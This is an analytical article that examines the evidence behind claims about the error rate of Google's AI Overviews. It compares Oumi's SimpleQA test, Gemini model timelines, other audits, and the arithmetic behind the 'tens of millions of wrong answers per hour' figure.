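| March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 for harder AI Overview questions in the US |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 for AI Overviews in the US |
| **October 2025** | **Oumi's first round** |
| 18 November 2025 | Google introduces Gemini 3 and plans to route hard questions to it |
| 16 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro for complex AI Overview questions, for paying subscribers using English |
| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3 becomes the default for AI Overviews worldwide |
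| **February 2026** | **Oumi's second round** |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default in AI Mode |
| By July 2026 | Google combines AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single experience |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default in AI Mode and handles the hardest AI Overview questions |
| By 3 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon in AI Mode for paying subscribers |

### What the timing proves

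Gemini 3 became the default model between the two rounds, which is consistent with it having caused the changes Oumi measured. It would be surprising if the new model had no effect. But two measurements four months apart aren't enough to separate its effect from that of anything else Google changed in the meantime.

One such change was to query fan-out. Reid wrote that Gemini 3 gave it a major upgrade, so Google's system could run more related searches and find pages it might previously have missed. If the October system failed to find the right page about an obscure award and the February system found it, the answer would improve even if both models were equally good at interpreting the pages they were given.

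The pool of pages also changed between October and February as people edited Wikipedia articles and published new pages, and Google may have adjusted how it ranks them. These changes probably had a small effect on most SimpleQA questions, because the facts are old and few people write about them. But when a question has only one or two relevant pages, a single correction could change the answer.

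Changes to Google's links could have affected the support results in particular. Oumi checked each overview against the linked passages, so if Google began linking to shorter passages, more claims would lack support even if the overviews stayed the same. The share of usable questions apparently rose from at most 10% in October to 37% in February, which suggests a change of this kind. Google may have shown overviews more often or linked to specific passages more consistently, or Oumi may have improved its program. Webb did not discuss the difference.

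The layout also changed on the day Gemini 3 became the default. According to Li, tapping "Show more" on an overview on a phone now led into AI Mode's chat interface. Oumi's program expanded each overview before taking a screenshot, so if it imitated a phone, it might have captured a different kind of text in February. If it imitated a desktop computer, which seems more likely, this change would not have affected it.

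Google could easily isolate the model's effect by giving both versions of Gemini the same questions and retrieved pages. Outsiders could have come close by testing more often. If Oumi had put the same 300 questions to Google every week from October to February, a jump in accuracy in the last week of January would have pointed to the new default model, while a gradual rise would have pointed to improvements elsewhere.

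Repeating the two-round design around a later upgrade would run into the same difficulty. Gemini 4 Hydrogen arrived two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Google ranks web pages. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) reported that Search would also draw on a wider range of websites.

### Did a reasoning model add unsupported claims?

Webb found the decline in support surprising. He wrote that others had observed more hallucinations in "thinking-based models", and that something similar could be happening here. Such models, also called reasoning models, work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. More steps might give a model more opportunities to add something that its sources don't contain.

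Webb did not name the observations he had in mind, and Oumi's test was not designed to check the idea. In May 2025, Google described Gemini 2.5 as a model that could think before answering, and it let developers limit the thinking or turn it off. If Gemini 2.5 generated the October overviews, the change in January was from one reasoning model to another, which also counts against the idea. Google might have turned the thinking off in October to save time and left it on in February, but it has not said so.

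A simpler possibility is that the overviews became longer, which would have given them more chances to fail on support. Among the correct matched overviews, 58% were fully supported in October and 40% in February. Suppose that each claim had a 76% chance of being supported in both rounds, and that the average overview grew from two claims to three. The share of fully supported overviews would then have fallen from

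0.76 × 0.76 = 58% to 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 44%,

which is most of the decline, although the individual claims were as well supported as before. February's overviews did contain about three claims on average in the larger set. Webb gave no such number for October, so the two claims are a guess. Oumi could settle this by publishing the share of supported claims for the matched queries in both rounds, as it did for the larger February set.

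The upgraded fan-out is another possible explanation. A system that reads more pages but shows about as many links as before will take more of its claims from pages that users can't see. This could have made the overviews both more accurate and less well supported, without Gemini adding claims that weren't in the pages it read.

A model that has memorized more facts could have a similar effect. It can add a correct detail, such as an artist's birthplace, that appears in none of the retrieved pages.

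Invented details would make the overviews less reliable, while true details without a source would only make them harder to check. To distinguish between these explanations, someone could check 100 unsupported claims from each round and count the false ones. If the share of false claims had stayed the same or fallen, the label "hallucination" would be misleading for much of the increase.

Oumi could also test the effect of the model directly. It has the linked passages for the matched queries, so it could have the developer versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 answer the same questions from the same passages. Google's customised search models may behave somewhat differently. Still, if Gemini 3 added many more unsupported claims than Gemini 2.5, that would be much better evidence for Webb's suggestion than the timing is.

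### Google's own figure of 28%

The Times presented Google's 28% error rate for Gemini 3 as similar to Oumi's results, but the two numbers measure different systems. A reader could wrongly conclude that Google had admitted to an error rate three times as high as Oumi's.

The 28% error rate apparently applies to Gemini 3 without search, since Google contrasted AI Overviews with Gemini operating on its own. The newspaper did not name the benchmark, but the figure would fit SimpleQA Verified, where 72% correct would be a plausible rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of roughly 55%.

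The 28% and 9% figures aren't comparable, mainly because of search but also because the questions were selected differently. A benchmark test counts every question, so a refusal lowers the model's share of correct answers. Oumi graded only overviews that Google showed and whose links passed the filter. If Google used SimpleQA Verified, its test also had corrected reference answers and left out the easiest questions.

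The difference between 28% and 9% therefore doesn't show that search eliminates two thirds of Gemini's errors. To measure what search contributes, Oumi could have asked Gemini 3 the 1,609 questions from February, with search turned off, and had GPT-5 grade the answers in the same way. If Gemini still got 28% wrong, search would account for the whole difference. If it got only 20% wrong, the questions would account for a good part of it.

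If the benchmark was SimpleQA Verified, Google's strongest model improved by about 17 points on questions it had to answer from memory, while the AI Overviews improved by 5 or 6. One would expect such a difference when a system can look things up, because the old model could often already find the facts that the new one has learned. The difference also makes it somewhat more plausible that Gemini 3 added more details from memory.

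### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Oumi's test on a later version of AI Overviews. The closest later measurement is by Xu and colleagues, who collected overviews in March and April 2026. They used different searches and checked claims differently, so their results can't be treated as a third round of Oumi's test.

The 91% accuracy figure therefore applies to AI Overviews in February 2026, shortly after Gemini 3 became the default. Accuracy may well have risen since then, but support for the claims can fall as accuracy rises, as it did in the February round.

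A third round would take less work than the first two because Oumi already has the program and the 1,609 questions that worked in February. Asking those questions again would produce far more matched queries than the 158 it had before. If half of them passed the filters, there would be about 800, enough to detect a change in accuracy of roughly 3 percentage points.

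## Comparing the result with a study of trending searches

Xu and colleagues, of Washington University in St. Louis, checked far more overviews than Oumi did and found that 11% of claims were unsupported, compared with a third in Oumi's February round. They collected the overviews between 13 March and 21 April, soon after Oumi's second round, and Google had announced no new default model for AI Overviews in between. They presented the study at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference in October 2026.

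### How the study worked

Each day for 40 days, a program took the searches trending in the United States from Google Trends and entered them into Google. It ran 55,393 searches, including repeats of those that trended for several days, and captured 7,583 overviews. People had typed these searches themselves, which partly addresses Google's complaint about SimpleQA, but the searches leaned heavily towards the news. Just over half were about sports, and only 278 were about health.

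Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model by xAI, then checked the overviews in two steps. It first split each overview into individual claims and reworded each claim so that it made sense on its own. From two sentences about the National Football League's 2026 draft, for example, it extracted five claims, including that the first round would begin on Thursday night. The average overview contained 13 claims.

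In the second step, Grok compared each of the 98,020 claims with the full text of the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the study | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source directly states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The sources support the claim only in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a source gave this time for the 2025 ceremony) | 4.4% |
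| Ambiguous | The sources disagree with one another | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one source has 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source mentions the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues counted clear and vague claims as supported. The remaining 11.0% is made up of 7.0 percentage points for claims that Grok did not find in the sources and 4.1 for claims that the sources contradicted or disagreed about. The two parts add up to 11.1 because of rounding.

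Two human annotators checked both steps. They read 1,379 claims that Grok had extracted from 100 overviews and found fault with only 24, but they also found 273 facts that Grok had missed, so about a sixth of the facts in the overviews never reached the second step. The annotators then labelled 100 claims, 20 for each of Grok's labels, and after settling their differences they agreed with Grok on 98. They confirmed all 60 of the ambiguous, incorrect and omitted labels, and the two labels they disagreed with were too lenient.

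### When overviews appear and which sites they cite

Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Questions that began with "how" produced an overview 84% of the time, and those that began with "who" did so 48% of the time. Longer searches were also more likely to produce one.

The 13.7% applies only to trending searches. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 8.1% of trending searches and 51.5% of 5,000 searches from ORCAS, a collection of real users' queries. They consider ORCAS the most representative set of searches in their study. Google may hold back overviews while a story is new. In the same study, overviews appeared for 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% of those that had started earlier.

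Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sites cited in overviews with that of the ordinary results on the first page, using ratings from 0 to 1 on which Reuters scores 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The cited sites averaged 0.73 and the ordinary results 0.61. Much of the difference probably comes from social media and video platforms, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the links in overviews. Facebook was the third most cited site in overviews, and it ranked second in Oumi's count, which supports the newspaper's finding about Facebook. But someone who ignored the overviews and read the whole first page would have come across more social media.

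But few people read the whole first page. The top three ordinary results averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the overviews for the same searches. The comparison is rough because the ratings covered only 60% of the overviews' links and about half of the other links.

### Why one study found 11% and the other 33%

The two studies differ in almost every part of the method.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 |
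|---|---|---|
| Searches | Questions about obscure facts | Trending searches |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text that counted as the source | Linked passages | Full pages, without social media |
| Judge model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | At least 39% | 42% |

The two studies' figures in the last row are surprisingly similar. This is partly a coincidence, because an overview with 13 claims has about four times as many chances to fail as one with three. Still, headlines based on whole overviews would have been nearly the same.

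Published data allow estimates for only a few of the differences, including the treatment of vague support. If Xu and colleagues had counted vague claims as unsupported, their figure would have been 15.4% instead of 11.0%. Grok's leniency could raise it further, since the annotators disagreed with one of the 20 clear labels they checked. If 5% of all clear labels were too generous, another 4.2% of claims would count as unsupported under a strict standard, for a total of just under 20%. But one mistake in 20 is weak evidence, and Oumi may have accepted some vague claims too, since HallOumi++ has a separate label for inferred ones.

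Leaving out social media had the opposite effect. The program did not download pages from sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, so Grok could not find support for claims that rested only on those pages. About 60% of the claims it labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews with at least one link to such a site. If the missing pages supported all those claims, only 5.3% of all claims would be unsupported, and the gap between the studies would be wider. Weather forecasts also raised the 11% a little, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the program read them.

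The size of a claim may matter more than any of this. Webb wrote that Oumi checked whether each sentence had support, while Grok judged single facts. A sentence with three facts can fail because of one. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, regardless of the others, the chance for the whole sentence is

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.70.

So 30% of such sentences would count as unsupported, almost as many as Oumi found, even though the individual facts were as well supported as in the other study. For sentences with two facts, the share would be 21%. The real effect is smaller if unsupported facts tend to occur together. Oumi has not published how many facts its sentences contained.

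Oumi's use of linked passages must also have raised its figure, by an unknown amount. But using full pages alone doesn't guarantee a low figure. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the public version of HallOumi to check health overviews against the full pages they cited, and found support for only 47% of the cited statements. In the health category of the trending searches, Grok found support for 95%. The HallOumi study used much longer health questions and passed a statement only if a page cited for that statement supported it, whereas Grok accepted support from any page cited in the overview.

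The judge models themselves may explain another large part of the gap. Two coders working with Agnoli and colleagues read 100 of the statements and judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi wrongly rejected 16 of those 67 and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 33. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, Oumi's 67% would mean a true support rate of

(0.67 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.579 / 0.670 = 86%.

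Only 14% of claims would then be unsupported, and most of the gap would disappear. This estimate is probably too generous to Google. HallOumi++ is more advanced than the public version, which the Northwestern University researchers ran in a compressed form that fits on a consumer graphics card, and the compression may have made it less accurate. If HallOumi++ wrongly rejected a quarter of all supported claims, the person who checked 25 overviews for Oumi should have noticed about a dozen such mistakes, but reported almost none.

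The effect of the topics on the results is unknown. Dozens of articles repeat the main facts of a trending story, so one of the pages that an overview cites will probably contain them. After Xu and colleagues set aside weather and other searches with constantly changing answers, support among the trending searches varied only between 86% and 95% across topics, but none of those topics consisted of obscure facts.

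Several of these differences could each account for a good part of the 22 points, so the two results are compatible. Sentence length and linked passages seem the most likely main causes, but this is a guess. Anyone could at least measure the effect of the judge models fairly easily by running both on the same overviews, because Xu and colleagues printed their full instructions to Grok, HallOumi is public, and Agnoli and colleagues have released their data.

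### Why the study can't confirm the 91%

Xu and colleagues compared overviews with their sources, not with the facts. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute Oumi's finding that 91% of the overviews were correct. Some of the 2.7% of claims labelled incorrect may even be true, since the cited page may be wrong or out of date.

A false claim can also have support, as with the hot-dog-eating contest. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the overview named Paul. Only one of the several sources it cited, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account, said he had won. Grok would probably have labelled this claim as omitted, but only because the program skipped Facebook.

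Agnoli and colleagues measured both support and accuracy in the same overviews and found practically no relationship between them (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a low rate of unsupported claims is not good evidence of a low error rate. Overviews that cited no sources scored about as well on medical content as those that did. One possible reason is that Gemini answered largely from its training data and Google attached the links afterwards, although the study could not test this.

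### Audits that measured correctness

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In September 2026 the researchers entered 3,611 questions into Google through a commercial search service and got overviews for 96% of them. GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 overviews. On an earlier set of answers that physicians had also graded, its grades agreed with the physicians' grades slightly more than the physicians' grades agreed with one another.

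The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. Of the lost points, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements, so the score doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. SimpleQA has no equivalent deduction, since an answer that consists of one name or date can hardly be incomplete.

Two other results are closer to an error rate, but they differ. GPT-4.1 checked 861 overviews for factual errors of any kind, and 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. Some of the overviews that did had passed the general check, so the general check misses errors.

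The 22.2% comes from questions with known traps, so it would be too high for health questions as a whole. But even if none of the other overviews contained an error, about 460 of the 3,474 (13%) would have contained a flagged claim. That is more than the 9% of overviews that Oumi found incorrect, but the two figures are hard to compare. The physicians' criteria apply to everything in an overview, whereas Oumi graded only the answer to the question. The health questions were also unusually long, with a median of 31 words, and often described a complicated situation.

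In September 2025, shortly before Oumi's first round, the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Google showed an overview for 28 of them. Human experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, gave the overviews 70 out of 100, compared with 64 for ChatGPT and 71 for Perplexity, the highest score of the six.

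That score combines accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and whether the answer carried suitable warnings, so a score of 70 does not mean that 70% of the answers were correct. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 28 overviews. But the experts could judge answers to questions that have no short reference answer. For example, one overview suggested that customers whose broadband is slower than promised could leave any contract without a penalty, but this right depends on whether the provider has signed up to a voluntary code.

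## Turning the error rate into wrong answers per hour

The most repeated number from the study is one that Oumi did not measure. According to the Times article, as carried by the Miami Herald, Google "provides tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The newspaper credited this to an analysis by Oumi, but Webb gave no hourly figure and neither account shows the calculation. It is easy to reconstruct:

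5 trillion searches a year ÷ 8,760 hours = 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 0.09 = 51 million wrong answers an hour.

That is about 860,000 a minute, which fits the newspaper's "hundreds of thousands".

The number of searches is the most reliable figure in the calculation. Google has put it at more than 5 trillion a year. According to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025), Rand Fishkin estimated 5.9 trillion in separate research. That estimate would raise the result to 61 million wrong answers per hour. The Daily Tribune (2026) gave a figure of about five trillion in March 2026 and reported that the volume was growing.

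### How often Google shows an overview

The calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. Many don't, and a search without an overview can't produce a wrong one. The full formula needs the activation rate, which is the share of searches on which an overview appears:

wrong overviews per hour = searches per hour × activation rate × error rate.

At an error rate of 9%, AI Overviews would give 10 million wrong answers per hour if they appeared on about a fifth of searches, and 20 million if they appeared on 39%. Many readers would take "tens of millions" to mean at least 20 million.

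Oumi's test can't supply this rate, because Webb did not report how often an overview appeared on the first attempt.

Google has told the CMA, the British competition regulator, what share of searches show an AI Overview, but the CMA blacked out the numbers in the published version. The CMA's *Appendix B* reports that the number of British searches with an overview was higher than the number of ChatGPT queries, and that in June 2025 ChatGPT received between 10% and 20% as many queries as Google Search. If overviews still outnumbered ChatGPT queries that month, they appeared on more than 10% of British searches.

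Outside estimates of how often overviews appear vary widely depending on which searches they cover. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 13.7% of trending searches, but the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* reported that overviews appear "in 86.7% of Google searches", but that figure came from the tracking company Peec AI, which had looked only at commercial searches.

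The calculation needs the share of searches that produce an AI Overview, with each search counted as often as people make it. The Pew Research Center came close with a study of real users, in which 18% of searches in March 2025 produced an AI summary. The rate was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for those of ten or more. Companies that track long lists of search terms can easily give rare searches too much weight. If they count each term once, a question that hardly anyone asks counts as much as the name of a popular website. According to SQ Magazine, nearly 60% of the terms in one study by Semrush, which sells search data, had no more than 100 searches a month.

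The newest estimates are much higher than Pew's. In July 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported the share of Google searches with AI Overviews as about 43% from the analytics firm Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. Similarweb's 43% is for the United States, according to its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

| Activation rate | Where it comes from | Wrong overviews per hour at a 9% error rate |
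|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lower limit for the UK in June 2025, from the CMA's data | 5 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending US searches, March–April 2026 | 7 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, US searches, mid-2026 | 22 million |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 | 25 million |
| 100% | Assumption that reproduces the Times's claim | 51 million |

Similarweb's 43% is probably the best current estimate, since it is recent and describes searches in general. It gives 22 million wrong overviews an hour, which would make "tens of millions" just about right by the summer of 2026, but only if the US rate holds worldwide and the error rate has not changed since February.

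It is less clear that the claim was right when the Times published it. SQ Magazine lists a rate of 15.7% from Semrush for November 2025 and about 48% from BrightEdge, another tracking company, for February 2026. Those rates would give 8 million and 25 million wrong answers per hour. Similarweb's earlier rates are uncertain too. Its *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026) put the US rate a year earlier at roughly a third, but Search Engine Roundtable recalled rates of 13% to 20% for about the same time.

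### Whether everyday searches fail as often

The 9% error rate comes from SimpleQA's obscure questions, which, as Google objected, are not what people usually search for. Calculating wrong answers per hour requires the error rate of the overviews that people actually see.

That rate could be well below 9%, because many people ask about things that thousands of pages explain correctly. But some of the easiest searches, such as typing two words to reach a familiar website, have little effect on the rate because Google rarely shows an overview for them. In the study of trending searches, two-word searches produced an overview only 3.4% of the time.

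The rate could also be higher, partly because the test leaves out recent news and requests for advice. In addition, SimpleQA counts each question once, while the hourly total counts a wrong overview every time someone sees it. If Google told everyone who asked on the day Hulk Hogan's death was reported that he was alive, that one mistake could add more to the total than thousands of wrong answers about obscure awards.

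For many searches, it isn't clear what would count as a wrong answer. Of the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected, 4,867 (64%) came from searches that were not phrased as questions. Someone who enters the name of a football team might want the score, the schedule or the latest transfer news. An overview about the team can contain a false statement, but there is no single reference answer to check it against.

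If AI Overviews appear on 43% of searches, each percentage point of error adds about 2.5 million wrong overviews an hour. An error rate of 3% would mean 7 million an hour, and 15% would mean 37 million. A rate of 6%, roughly what remains of Oumi's 9% after correcting for faulty reference answers, would mean 15 million. Oumi's test can't show which rate is closest to the true one, because it contains only one kind of question.

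One study could measure both unknown rates. Volunteers would let researchers record their Google searches, and fact-checkers would grade a random 1,000 of the overviews that appeared. If 9% were wrong, the margin of error from chance would be just under 2 percentage points either way, equivalent to a little over 4 million overviews an hour. The volunteers would have to resemble Google's users, which is hard to arrange across 200 countries. But even a result for one country would be a large improvement.

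### How the number changed as others repeated it

Some of the first retellings called the errors lies. On 7 April, the technology site Ars Technica wrote of "hundreds of thousands of lies going out every minute of the day". Slashdot quoted the sentence under the headline *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour*. A lie normally involves an intention to deceive, which Oumi did not test for, and some of the supposed lies were probably correct answers to faulty questions. Slashdot's "millions" was safer than the newspaper's "tens of millions", because it holds at every activation rate in the table.

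Other outlets changed the figure. Digital Today, citing the Ars Technica article, wrote of millions of incorrect answers an hour and tens of millions a day. Search Engine Land told readers that they could be getting "millions of inaccurate answers every day", then that tens of millions of answers an hour might be wrong, although even 10 million an hour would be 240 million a day. TechSpot reported more than 57 million an hour, apparently because it rounded the error rate from 9% to 10% before multiplying, which adds nearly 6 million wrong answers an hour.

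Popular Science's *Study* (2026) kept the hourly figure but overstated the accuracy finding. It reported that nine out of ten summaries were "correct and reputably sourced", but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links.

The clearest version appeared on the news site TechRepublic on 21 April. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, calculated 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or 616 million a day, and stated the assumption that overviews appear on 50% of searches. The "hundreds of millions" in the title covers a day, while the newspaper's "tens of millions" covers an hour. Chandler's daily figure works out to about 26 million an hour, half of what the Times's method gives.

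In a July article, Ortiz pointed out that the hourly figure is hard to determine because not every search triggers an overview. The same article quotes the data scientist David Bader, who presents "tens of millions of wrong answers every hour" as an established fact.

### Does the total matter more than the rate?

Bader told Ortiz that people should worry about the scale of the errors more than the accuracy rate, and called the result "misinformation operating at industrial scale". Scale is a good reason to worry, because a 9% error rate would do little damage in a product that few people used, but when billions use it, even rare kinds of error affect many of them. Nobody has measured how often a wrong overview leads someone to make a harmful decision, but if it were one time in a thousand, 22 million wrong overviews an hour would lead to 22,000 harmful decisions an hour.

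People also seem to do little checking. Chandler cites a July 2025 Pew study in which users who saw an overview clicked one of its links in only 1% of visits. Some may have checked in other ways, and many probably had no reason to, but readers will not catch most wrong overviews by following the links.

A large total doesn't by itself show that the product is bad, because anything that billions of people use will produce many errors. The same multiplication gives about 223 million correct overviews an hour. The 22 million wrong ones an hour come to six or seven a month for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews monthly. Search Engine Roundtable said in April, in response to the study, that 91% didn't seem very inaccurate.

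The Decoder raised a stronger objection, that the study did not examine whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results. Websites contain mistakes too, and people misread them. Suppose users would get a wrong answer 5% of the time without overviews. If overviews appeared in 43% of searches and were wrong 9% of the time, they would add about 10 million wrong answers an hour, assuming users believed them. If users would have been wrong 12% of the time without overviews, the overviews would instead prevent about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

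The newspaper's examples don't settle this. Stephen Punwasi would have been better off without the overview about Hulk Hogan, but someone who checked Wikipedia for the year Bob Marley's museum opened would have found two different years and might have picked the wrong one.

An experiment could settle this, and researchers have already run one with nearly the right design. According to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*, Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 1,065 people in the United States to search with or without AI Overviews for two weeks in January and February 2026. This was around the time of Oumi's second round of tests. When overviews appeared, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72%. Xu and colleagues report that participants who saw overviews were no more satisfied than those who didn't.

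Those results cover clicks and satisfaction, not whether people found the right answer. To measure accuracy, the researchers could have given every participant ten factual questions to look up and compared the two groups' final answers. With about 5,000 answers in each group, they could probably have detected a difference of 2 percentage points.

### Is Google worse than its rivals?

Pratik Verma told the Times that Google was about as accurate as any of the leading AI systems, and he advised, "Never trust one source."

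The available scores roughly fit this view. GPT-4o with web search scored 90% on SimpleQA, almost the same as Google's 91%, though DeepSeek scored clearly higher at 97.1%. However, OpenAI and DeepSeek graded their own systems. In the small Which? test of everyday questions, Google's overviews scored between ChatGPT and Perplexity, which also suggests that Google is fairly typical.

Oumi could have made a much better comparison with little extra work by putting the 1,609 questions from February to ChatGPT and Perplexity in the same week and having GPT-5 grade all the answers. If the rivals had also scored about 91%, the errors would look like a general weakness of AI search. If they had scored 97%, Google would have made three times as many mistakes as its rivals.
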